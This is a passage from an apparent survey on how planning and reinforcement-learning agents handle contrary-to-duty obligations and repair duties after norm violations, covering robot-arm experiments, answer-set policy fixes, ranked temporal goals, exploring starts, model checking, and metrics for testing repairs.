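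Repairs can also conflict. If one norm requires a report after a crossing and another forbids it, the 2006 logic removes both from the chain and leaves only "stay off". Governatori and Rotolo regard the result as a harmless, if bizarre, way of restating the ban, but it is as unhelpful as a trap state to an agent that has already crossed.

*A Reduction in Violation Logic* (Lang, 2020) showed that a substantial fragment of the logic of ⊗ translates into classical modal logic, so much of the reasoning about chains needs no specialized logic. The logic determines which duty is in force, but the agent still needs a way to carry it out.

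### A robot arm with a duty to leave

*Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) connected such a chain to a planner. A simulated robot arm pushes a 9 cm cube across a three-by-three grid of cells, each about 13 cm wide. The cube must stay out of the centre cell. In each of eight tasks, it starts in an outer cell and must reach the opposite one. Each agent attempted every task 50 times with small variations, for a total of 400 runs per agent.

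The arm chooses its pushes by planning, not by learning from reward. At each step, its planner tries out sequences of up to three pushes in a world model, a neural network that predicts the result of each push. The arm makes the first push of the best sequence and then plans again. The planner receives a camera image and the arm's joint readings, but not the cube's position. Small trained readouts, called probes, estimate that position from the network's internal state.

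The central rule is the chain "not in the centre ⊗ leave the centre". When the second duty comes into force, it replaces the planner's goal with the nearest legal cell. When a coloured sign turns yellow, the cube has to check in at a yellow cell. If it has behaved well, the sign turns green and permits the cube to cross the centre. The green sign switches off both the ban and the duty to leave because they belong to one chain.

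Waldner and colleagues compared agents that use the same planner but treat predicted breaches differently:

- The "realistic" agent ignores the law.
- The "deviant" agent puts a price on each breach and accepts it if it brings the cube more than half a cell closer to its goal.
- The "social" agent discards every push that it expects to be illegal.
- The "oracle" follows the same rules as the social agent but knows the cube's true position.

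The social agent kept every part of the cube out of illegal cells in 64.7% of runs, 5.9 times as often as the realistic agent. The oracle did so in 93% of runs, so most of the social agent's failures came from errors in perception and prediction. When the planner added a 4 cm margin to the cube, the social agent's rate rose to 88.7%, and it also reached its goal more often.

Without the margin, the social agent reached its goal in only 66.2% of runs, compared with 99.8% for the realistic agent, because another rule turns the sign red if the cube has been in the centre before it checks in. A red sign requires the cube to be in the centre while the original ban still forbids it, and a further rule resolves this conflict by forbidding all movement. Leaving the centre does not erase the record of having been there. A cube that enters illegally, fulfils its repair duty by leaving and then checks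 in is therefore stuck for the rest of the run, in something very like a trap state. A designer could avoid this by clearing the record once the cube has left.

### A new rule in the middle of a run

A second experiment put the cube in violation by changing the law. At the third time step, Waldner and colleagues turned the sign white and added a rule that a white sign obliges the cube to return to its starting cell. This also revoked any permission a green sign had given the cube to be in the centre.

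The cube was in the centre at that moment in 152 of the 400 runs. In 112 of these, it had been there legally until the change. By the next time step, the arm had pushed it into a legal cell in 114 of the 152 runs (75%). The cube returned to its starting cell in 329 of the 400 runs (82.3%).

These figures show that the system can respond to a breach it did not plan for, without new training. They are weaker evidence for the repair duty itself. The starting cell is never the centre, so the new rule alone would also have made the arm push the cube out. Waldner and colleagues report no runs with the new rule but without the duty to leave, so their results don't separate the two effects. Leaving a cell also requires no memory of an earlier breach.

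### When the agent misperceives its own breach

The duty to leave comes into force only if the system locates the cube in the centre. If the cube is there but the probe places it in the next cell, the prover cannot establish that the agent has violated the first duty. The duty to leave then never comes into force, and the planner continues towards its original goal.

Errors of this size occur. On average, the predicted position of the cube after a push was 3.1 cm from the true one. In 10% of cases the error was at least 6.7 cm, the distance from the middle of a cell to its edge, and in 1% it exceeded the width of a cell. These errors come from both the world model's prediction and the probe's reading, so the probe may be more accurate when it only reads the cube's present position.

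The opposite error, a false alarm, occurred 68 of the 129 times the social agent's duty to leave came into force. In those 68 cases the cube was not in the centre, and the agent broke off its task to repair a breach it had not committed.

Waldner and colleagues do not count missed breaches, but their audit allows an estimate. The ban on the centre was in force at 841 of the social agent's steps. The cube was actually outside the centre at 766 of these steps and inside it at the other 75. The duty to leave came into force correctly at 61 steps, which suggests that the agent missed about 14 breaches, nearly one in five.

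A missed reading matters less here than it would for other repairs, such as reporting a past breach. While the cube stays in the centre, the system can still detect it in the next image. Once the cube has left the centre, later images don't show that it was there, so a breach the system missed would go unreported.

In planning, a safety margin keeps the cube further from the forbidden cell. If a designer applied the same margin to the test for a breach that requires repair, the system would miss fewer real breaches but raise more false alarms.

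The designer must also decide what counts as being in the cell. When Waldner and colleagues rescored the same runs on the ban alone, the social agent complied in 65.5% of them if any part of the cube counted as being in the cell, and in 94.8% if only its midpoint counted. This decision also determines when a duty to leave the cell begins.

### Changing a trained agent's decisions

The robot's planner plans every push from scratch. Adam and Eiter (2025) instead start with an agent that has already learned its task, and change its decisions after it has violated a norm. *ASP-Driven Emergency Planning for Norm Violations in Reinforcement Learning* calls the result a policy fix. In its example, an agent has learned to cross a garden as quickly as possible and tramples a plant on the way. Someone then adds the norm "do not kill". This agent could be retrained in a reasonable time, but retraining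 a more complex one, such as a self-driving car, may take too long while it is in operation.

A policy fix at time t is a new policy that minimises

max Σ p(s, t′),

where p(s, t′) is the penalty for violating the norm in state s at time t′, the sum covers all times after t, and the maximum covers everything that the environment might do. If several policies have the same worst case, the fix is the one that stays closest to the action ranking in the agent's Q-table. A second version maximises the expected reward minus the penalty, so that the task can sometimes outweigh the norm.

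Finding such a policy for the whole future is usually too slow, so Adam and Eiter plan only the next k steps and can replan after each one. They use answer-set programming (ASP), in which a programmer describes a problem with logical rules and a solver finds the sets of facts that satisfy them. One part of the program generates k actions, and another checks them against every possible behaviour of the environment. Violating an ordinary constraint excludes a plan, while violating a "weak constraint" only adds a penalty, so the solver can still find a plan when every option violates a weak constraint.

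In the garden with plants, the agent can go around them by looking two steps ahead. Frogs are harder to avoid because they may jump in any direction. A plan that rules out every possible collision protects the frogs, but it might prevent the agent from ever reaching its target.

Whether an agent gets out of a breach can depend on how many steps ahead its planner looks. Suppose a courier in the middle of a wide lawn needs three steps to leave it, and each step that ends on the lawn adds a penalty of 1. If the planner looks three steps ahead, the penalty is 2 for leaving and 3 for staying, so the courier leaves. If it looks only two steps ahead, the penalty is 2 either way, and the planner follows the old Q-table, which doesn't take the norm into account.

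Policy fixes cover only maintenance norms, which the agent must obey at every moment. A fix therefore helps an agent stop violating a norm, but it doesn't cover a duty to report by nightfall. Neufeld and colleagues point out that the same limit applies to a 2025 successor that builds the fixes into agents with neural networks.

Answer-set programs can express contrary-to-duty obligations. Schmitt (2025), in *Deontic Challenges Combined with ASP Planning*, paired Q-learning with an answer-set planner and tested the combination on such obligations in an extended version of FrozenLake, a small grid game. *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (2025) describes a planner that ranks plans by the severity of their penalties and the time they take, and uses different priorities in an emergency.

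### Ranked goals

The compensation operator gives "crosses and reports" and "crosses and pays" the same status, although the chain ranks the first higher. Governatori and Rotolo suggested that a later version could add degrees of violation, as an existing logic of "ordered disjunction" does. In that logic, "A, or failing that B" is true to degree 1 if A is true and to degree 2 if only B is true.

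Li, Rahmani and Fu (2023), in *Probabilistic Planning with Prioritized Preferences over Temporal Logic Objectives*, combine ordered disjunction with LTLf. Given an ordered list of n formulas, a run has a dissatisfaction score of k/(n + 1) if the kth formula is the first one it satisfies, and a score of 1 if it satisfies none. They translate the list into an automaton that tracks all the formulas and determines the score when the run ends. The agent then looks for the policy with the lowest expected score in the extended MDP.

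This gives the courier the three grades that a single formula could not express. The list is "deliver and never cross", then "deliver and report every crossing". Delivering by the long route scores 1/3, crossing and reporting scores 2/3, and crossing without reporting scores 1. The courier takes the long route when it is open and otherwise crosses and reports, and the designer has no penalties to tune.

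However, the even spacing of the scores affects decisions under uncertainty. Suppose the long route succeeds with probability 0.6 and otherwise leaves the parcel undelivered. Its expected score is 0.6 · 1/3 + 0.4 · 1 = 0.60, which is lower, and so better, than the 0.67 for crossing and reporting. Now the designer adds a third option, "deliver and pay for new grass". The long route's expected score becomes 0.6 · 1/4 + 0.4 · 1 = 0.55, while crossing and reporting now scores 0.50. The courier switches to crossing, although neither plan involves paying. Adding a last resort to a chain may therefore weaken the primary obligation.

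Each run also has only one score. After the first crossing, the courier can no longer satisfy "never cross", so further crossings don't change the score as long as it reports each of them. The method can join several lists by priority, but this brings back a form of the trap state, because a run that fails every option on one list scores 1 overall, however well it does on the others.

Li and colleagues tested the method, without norms or repairs, on robots in eight-by-eight grids where a move sometimes goes astray. Each plan took at most a tenth of a second to compute. A robot with the goal "visit b, or failing that a or c" was more likely to reach b from most starting cells than a robot with the unranked goal "visit a, b or c", but it was less likely to reach a or c.

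### Ranking futures by how ideal they are

In *Dyadic Obligations over Complex Actions as Deontic Constraints in the Situation Calculus*, Claßen and Delgrande derive the ranking from the norms themselves. The situation calculus is a logic for reasoning about actions, in which a situation is the sequence of actions that led to it.

For Forrester's two norms, every action except murder obeys both and has rank 0. The method then keeps only the norms whose condition arises only when the agent violates a norm. This keeps "If you murder, do it gently" and drops the ban on murder. Gentle murder obeys the remaining norm and has rank 1. Any other murder has rank 2.

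The planner adds up these ranks over each sequence of actions and looks for the sequence with the lowest total. The total never falls, because Claßen and Delgrande assume that nothing can undo a bad act. A repair can still be worthwhile if omitting it would add to the total. For example, a courier that has already incurred the penalty for crossing can still avoid the penalty for silence.

The ranking has some odd results. Two of Claßen and Delgrande's norms require people to eat pizza with their hands, but not to eat anything else that way. Eating pizza with one's hands still has rank 1, so the agent should preferably avoid pizza. Claßen and Delgrande acknowledge this side effect, which occurs because their method treats an exception to a norm like a mild violation. In Chisholm's case, helping the neighbours unannounced has the same rank as staying at home without telling them, although only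 helping them fulfils the primary obligation.

The temporal norms in this system also link only consecutive actions, so they can require a report immediately after a crossing, but not at some point before nightfall. *Obligation-Producing Actions in Situation Calculus* (Kalala, Kiringa and Yeap, 2026) offers a better basis for lasting duties. In its version, an action can create an obligation that persists until something explicitly ends it. For example, unlocking a door creates a duty to get it locked again. The same mechanism could store a courier's duty to report. But the paper drops the ranking of situations, so its logic does not determine which of two breaches is worse.

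### What each planner must know

All these planners predict the results of actions the agent has not yet taken, and each needs a different kind of model to do so:

| Approach | Model of the world |
|---|---|
| Waldner and colleagues | a learned network that predicts the effect of each push, and a probe for each feature the norms refer to |
| Adam and Eiter | every possible result of each action, without probabilities |
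| Li and colleagues | the probability of every result of each action |
| Claßen and Delgrande | logical axioms that describe how each action changes the world |

A courier using Q-learning needs no such model, but it has to practise a repair before it can perform one. A courier with a correct model can plan its first report without having crossed the lawn. If it learns the model from experience, and mostly from compliant runs, it sees few examples of what follows a breach, so the model's predictions are likely to be worst where the courier needs them to plan a repair.

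## Testing what a trained agent does after a violation

A well-trained courier gets so little practice at reporting that its response to a crossing depends on a few Q-table entries that training has hardly changed. Ordinary test runs rarely reach those entries either. To know what the courier does after a breach, a designer has to cause breaches deliberately in both training and testing.

### Why compliance leaves the repair untrained

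Q-learning changes the entry for reporting in the state "report due" only when the courier is in that state and reports.

Suppose that p₁ is 5 and p₂ is 2, which is enough to make an optimal courier take the long route and report if it ever crosses. After a crossing, delivering in silence is worth 10 − 2 = 8 and reporting first is worth 0.9 · 10 = 9. The table starts at zero, the learning rate is 0.5, and the courier gets to the far side of the lawn only by crossing it. The two entries then grow as follows:

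| Times tried | Entry for silence | Entry for reporting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 6.00 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 7.00 | 4.50 |
| 4 | 7.50 | 6.19 |
| 5 | 7.75 | 7.31 |
| 6 | 7.88 | 8.02 |

The courier learns the value of reporting more slowly because the benefit comes a step later. After the first report, the entry for reporting stays at zero because the courier has not yet learned that a delivery can follow.

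Until about the sixth report, the courier prefers silence and reports only when it explores. Suppose it explores on one step in ten by picking one of two actions at random, so it takes the less preferred action 5% of the time. Once it prefers the long route, it crosses in 5% of its runs and reports in 5% of those, so it reports in one run in 400 on average. Six reports then take about 2,400 runs. If training stops after 1,000, the courier will probably stay silent after its first accidental crossing, even though its penalties are correct.

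A larger p₂ leaves the courier less to learn in this state. If p₂ is above 10, one silent delivery pushes the entry for silence below zero, and reporting becomes the preferred action before the courier has tried it.

Penalties can reduce exploration further. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) describes a deep Q-network that soon stopped exploring and moved back and forth between two states, avoiding failure but never reaching its goal. A neural network estimates the value of an unfamiliar state from similar ones, so it may treat the far side of the lawn like any other place near the destination, where the best action is to deliver.

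### Starting runs after a breach

According to *Exploring Restart Distributions* (2018), Sham Kakade and John Langford showed in 2002 that, under certain conditions, starting training runs from a more even spread of states improves learning, even if the agent will always start from the same place once deployed. This result gives a theoretical basis for starting training runs in states that the agent would otherwise rarely visit, such as "report due".

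*Position* (2024), a critique of how researchers test learning agents, reports an experiment in which agents moved through four rooms with a small reward ten steps away and a larger one seventeen steps away. Some agents began their runs in states they had rarely visited. These agents learned to act well in a larger part of the rooms than agents that always began in the same place, although no agent's values came close to the optimum everywhere.

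Runs in the experiment started in visited states with probability inversely proportional to the number of earlier visits, and never in unvisited states. A courier that has never crossed the lawn would therefore never start in "report due", so the designer has to add it to the starting states by hand. If one run in five starts there, six reports take about 500 runs instead of 2,400. The extra starts do not weaken the ban on crossing, because the correct values in a Q-table do not depend on where the runs begin.

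The starting state must include the automaton's state. A courier placed on the far side of the lawn with its automaton in "clean" gets no practice at reporting. The designer can also set the automaton to "report due" without any crossing, so that the courier practises reporting without damaging the grass. This works for duties to report or apologise, whose only trigger is the record of a breach.

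An agent can practise a duty to limit damage only once damage has occurred, so it should practise in a simulator. *Improved Exploring Starts by Kernel Density Estimation-Based State-Space Coverage Acceleration* (2021) notes that every exploring-starts method assumes a free choice of starting state. For industrial machines, it proposes using a simple controller to steer the machine to the chosen state. With a norm, that controller would have to commit the violation to reach the state that follows it.

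### Learning without any violations

Some researchers instead want an agent that commits no violations even while it learns. In *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* (Scheutz and Little, 2025), the agent watches demonstrators who obey the norms. It treats an action as obligatory in a state if all demonstrators take it there, and as permitted if only some do. It treats everything it has not observed as forbidden. It uses Q-learning to choose among the permitted actions.

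The experiments used a simulated supermarket with norms against shoplifting, collisions and blocking the exit, among others. In one task, the agent had to fetch a shopping basket. From 1,000 demonstrations, it derived a single obligatory action for 278 of the 349 relevant positions, so it had little left to learn. It completed the task almost every time from the start of training, whereas an ordinary Q-learning agent needed about 1,500 episodes to become reliable. On the full shopping trip, an ordinary agent sometimes committed more than 50 violations per episode early in training.

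The experiment still involved violations, because the demonstrators were Q-learning agents that had learned from penalties. This would not matter with human demonstrators. Many of the "obligations" are also probably just the shortest way to the baskets, and Scheutz and Little acknowledge that an action their agent classifies as obligatory may only be the best one.

The method relies on actions always having their intended effect. If someone pushes the agent into a state that no demonstrator visited, every action there counts as forbidden and the agent, in Scheutz and Little's words, "has no knowledge of how to get out". They suggest it might try actions until it is back in a familiar state. This could get a courier off the lawn, but the courier would then continue as if nothing had happened.

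The second suggestion is more useful for repairs. By comparing two shopping trips, the agent also derived general obligations, such as having paid at some point. A shopper that finds itself outside with unpaid goods could infer from this that it should go back and pay. But this only covers primary obligations that the agent can still fulfil. If the demonstrators never break a norm, the agent never sees them apologise for a breach, so it cannot learn to apologise by watching them. The designer would have to include demonstrations that begin after a staged breach and add the record of the breach to the state.

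*Safe-Support Q-Learning* (Lim, Jeong and Lee, 2026) also keeps unsafe states out of training. Its agent explores with a policy that stays within a set of safe states, and a penalty keeps the policy it learns close to that one. The agent therefore gets no experience of acting outside the set.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained agents in 24 random grid worlds to avoid coins that carried a reward. During training, a shield blocked every move that would have broken this rule. When they removed the shield, agents that had followed only their rewards had, on average, less than a 20% chance of complying, because they had never learned to avoid the violations that the shield prevented.

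Methods with "recovery" in their name do not fill this gap. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) uses a backup policy to steer the agent away from danger, but its recoverable states all lie inside the safe set, so recovery takes place before a breach. *RECREG* (2026) extends the approach to rules about whole runs, and its guarantee assumes that every run starts in a safe state. It trains the backup policy with the same cost for every run that violates the rule, regardless of when the violation occurs. This removes any benefit from postponing a violation, but it also means that training does not favor one response to a violation over another.

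### Checking the states after a breach with logic

A model checker, a program that calculates whether a system satisfies a formula, can examine a state even if the agent rarely visits it. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas use one to check contrary-to-duty obligations. In their logic, Expected Act Utilitarian deontic logic, an agent ought to ensure A if every action with the highest expected reward guarantees A. In the version for whole policies, the agent ought to ensure A if every optimal policy guarantees A. Here A can contain a probability, as in "with a probability of at least 0.75, the drone never flies over the playground".

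The check for a whole policy has three steps:

1. Calculate an optimal policy from the transition probabilities and rewards.
2. Remove every action that this policy does not choose.
3. Use the model checker to test whether the remaining system satisfies A.

If several policies are equally good, the program picks one, so it can report an obligation that another optimal policy would not support.

To test a contrary-to-duty obligation, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas find the states that follow a violation and run the model checker from those states. Their example is a drone that carries hazardous material in high wind. Each move succeeds with probability 0.7, and otherwise the drone slips in another direction. A checkpoint next to the start has a high reward, so the drone ought to reach it at the next step with probability at least 0.7. If it slips north towards the playground instead, it ought to return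 to the start with probability at least 0.6, so that it can try again. To check this second obligation, they force the drone north and run the model checker from that position.

A drone that heads for the checkpoint but slips has already given itself the required 0.7 chance of reaching it. On a strict reading, it has therefore fulfilled its primary obligation and only missed the intended result. But the procedure works the same way for a real breach.

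The duty to return also depends only on where the drone is. In another test, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas allowed the drone to fly over the playground if it visited the checkpoint. Its policy had no memory, so it could not switch to the shorter route after the visit. The policy that visited the checkpoint had a value of less than 40, compared with almost 120 for the one that avoided the playground. To check a duty to report a past breach, a designer would have to run the model checker on the extended MDP.

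For the coverage problem, the check's most important limitation is that it concerns an optimal agent. In Makarova and Abbas's *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), an agent meets its obligation if it in fact acts optimally. The courier that has reported only two or three times is obligated to report, because reporting is optimal, but its Q-table would make it stay silent. A designer can detect this by using the courier's learned policy instead of the optimal one in the first step. Running both versions also helps locate the fault. If the optimal policy fails the check, the penalties are wrong, and if only the learned policy fails, the courier needs more practice.

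The method can handle fairly large models. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas checked each obligation in about 20 to 25 seconds on a model with 50,000 states and over three million transitions. They built this model from recorded runs of a random policy. If they had recorded a compliant agent instead, the model might have lacked the states that follow a breach.

### Obligations from rewards and obligations from outside

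On this definition, the courier's obligations change with its penalties. If p₂ is 2, it ought to report a crossing, but if p₂ is 0.5, its best option after a crossing is to deliver at once, so it ought to stay silent. A law that requires a report applies regardless of what the courier gains by reporting. The check therefore tests whether the rewards make the required behaviour optimal, and the requirement has to come from a source other than the rewards.

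A designer can reconcile the two by adjusting the rewards until the required obligation follows from them. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which applied an earlier version of the logic to self-driving cars, named this as a next step. Neufeld and colleagues do something very similar when they calculate the smallest penalties.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas leave the rewards alone and change the policy. Their program adjusts the policy to raise the probability of complying while that probability is below the required level, and to raise the expected reward once it is high enough. When the drone had to avoid the playground with a probability of at least 0.75, its expected reward fell from 142 to about 120.

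Makarova and Abbas also separate the explicit reward, which describes the agent's mission, from the norm, which corresponds to a second, implicit reward that nobody has to write down. Their algorithm starts from a policy that complies with the norm. It then goes through the states one by one and switches to a better action if there is one that keeps the probability of complying high enough. They prove that the result is a local optimum, meaning that no change in a single state would earn more without breaking the constraint. This can be far from the best policy. In one test with six states, the algorithm stopped at a value of 26.0 when 78.7 was possible. Occasional random choices helped it escape such policies.

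The algorithm allows every action in states from which the agent can no longer comply. In another test, a robot had to reach a goal without first entering a hazard, and the best policy achieved this with a probability of 0.9. In the remaining tenth of the runs, the robot entered the hazard, where the algorithm chose the robot's next action by the mission reward alone. The hazard thus acts like an automaton's trap state, although the method uses no automaton. A designer could add a second constraint for these states, such as requiring the robot to leave the hazard within two steps with a probability of at least 0.9.

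### What to measure

A test should report how often the agent violates its primary obligations and, separately, what share of the resulting duties it fulfils. Results from Waldner and colleagues' robot arm, which had to keep a cube out of the centre cell and remove it if it got in, show why. The table gives the figures for three of their agents:

| Agent | Runs that obeyed the ban | Duty to leave in force | False alarms | Duty fulfilled | Real breaches repaired, at least |
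|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social (avoids predicted breaches) | 65.5% | 129 | 68 | 113 (88%) | 45 of 61 (74%) |
| Deviant (puts a price on breaches) | 44.8% | 141 | 57 | 133 (94%) | 76 of 84 (90%) |
| Realistic (ignores the law) | 11.3% | 203 | 58 | 59 (29%) | 1 of 145 (1%) |

The deviant agent broke the ban more often than the social agent but fulfilled the duty to leave more reliably, perhaps because it usually entered the centre on its way to somewhere else. A single compliance score would not show this difference.

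The last column is calculated from Waldner and colleagues' results, which do not report it. They count a duty as fulfilled if it "also held in ground truth", and during a false alarm the cube is outside the centre anyway. The 113 fulfilled duties may therefore include all 68 false alarms, which leaves at least 45 real repairs. For the realistic agent, almost all of the 59 successes may be false alarms. A test should count false alarms separately and include an agent that ignores the norms, to show how often the duty is fulfilled by chance.

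The figures are also counts of steps, so a cube that stays in the centre for three steps is counted three times. For a duty with a deadline, it is better to count each breach once and record whether the agent repaired it, missed the deadline or ended the run with the duty still open. Without the third category, a courier that delivers before its report is due would appear to have no failures.

Breaches that the environment forces on the agent also need to be separate from those it chooses. The merchant cannot avoid the first dangerous area, so entering it reveals nothing about how much the merchant respects the ban. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, offer two measures that a designer can use for this. The scope of agency in a state is the difference between the highest and the lowest probability of an event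 that any policy could achieve:

σ = P_max − P_min

The intention quotient locates the agent's own policy between these extremes:

ρ = (P_agent − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

Suppose the wind can blow the courier onto the lawn. The probability that it ends up there is 0.1 on the safest path, 0.3 on a path along the edge and 1 if it walks straight across. The scope of agency is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so the courier has a lot of influence over the outcome. The intention quotient for the edge path is (0.3 − 0.1)/0.9 = 0.22, which suggests carelessness more than a deliberate crossing.

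Both measures depend on which policies the designer compares. When the long route is closed, every policy that delivers the parcel crosses the lawn. If the designer compares only those policies, the scope of agency is 0 and the breach is forced. If the designer also includes standing still, the scope is 1 and the courier has chosen to cross. Cano Córdoba and colleagues exclude unreasonable policies, such as stopping a car when nobody is nearby, and a designer must likewise judge whether abandoning the delivery is reasonable.

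The result also depends on which point in the run the designer examines. Once the wind has caught the courier, the courier can no longer avoid the breach, but it chose the path along the edge several steps earlier. Alcaraz makes a similar point about Neufeld's experiments, where agents violated norms in deadlocks they could have avoided. A breach should therefore count as forced only if the agent could not reasonably have avoided it from the start of the run.

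A well-trained agent commits so few violations that ordinary test runs provide little evidence of how reliably it repairs them. If it repairs all 20 violations in a test, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% takes about 300 violations, all of them repaired. The designer can produce enough cases by starting test runs in states that follow a violation, or by changing a rule during the run, as Waldner and colleagues did.

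These runs should involve many separately trained agents, because a few random visits during training can decide what each one does after a breach. *Position* found that a common method of calculating confidence intervals for comparisons between algorithms needed between 10 and 100 training runs per algorithm and environment to be reliable, while influential papers often used five or fewer. Forced breaches also cannot replace chosen ones in the results, because a courier may report every crossing the tester arranges and still stay silent after those it chooses. This could happen if it chooses to cross mainly when it is in a hurry and has the most to lose by reporting.
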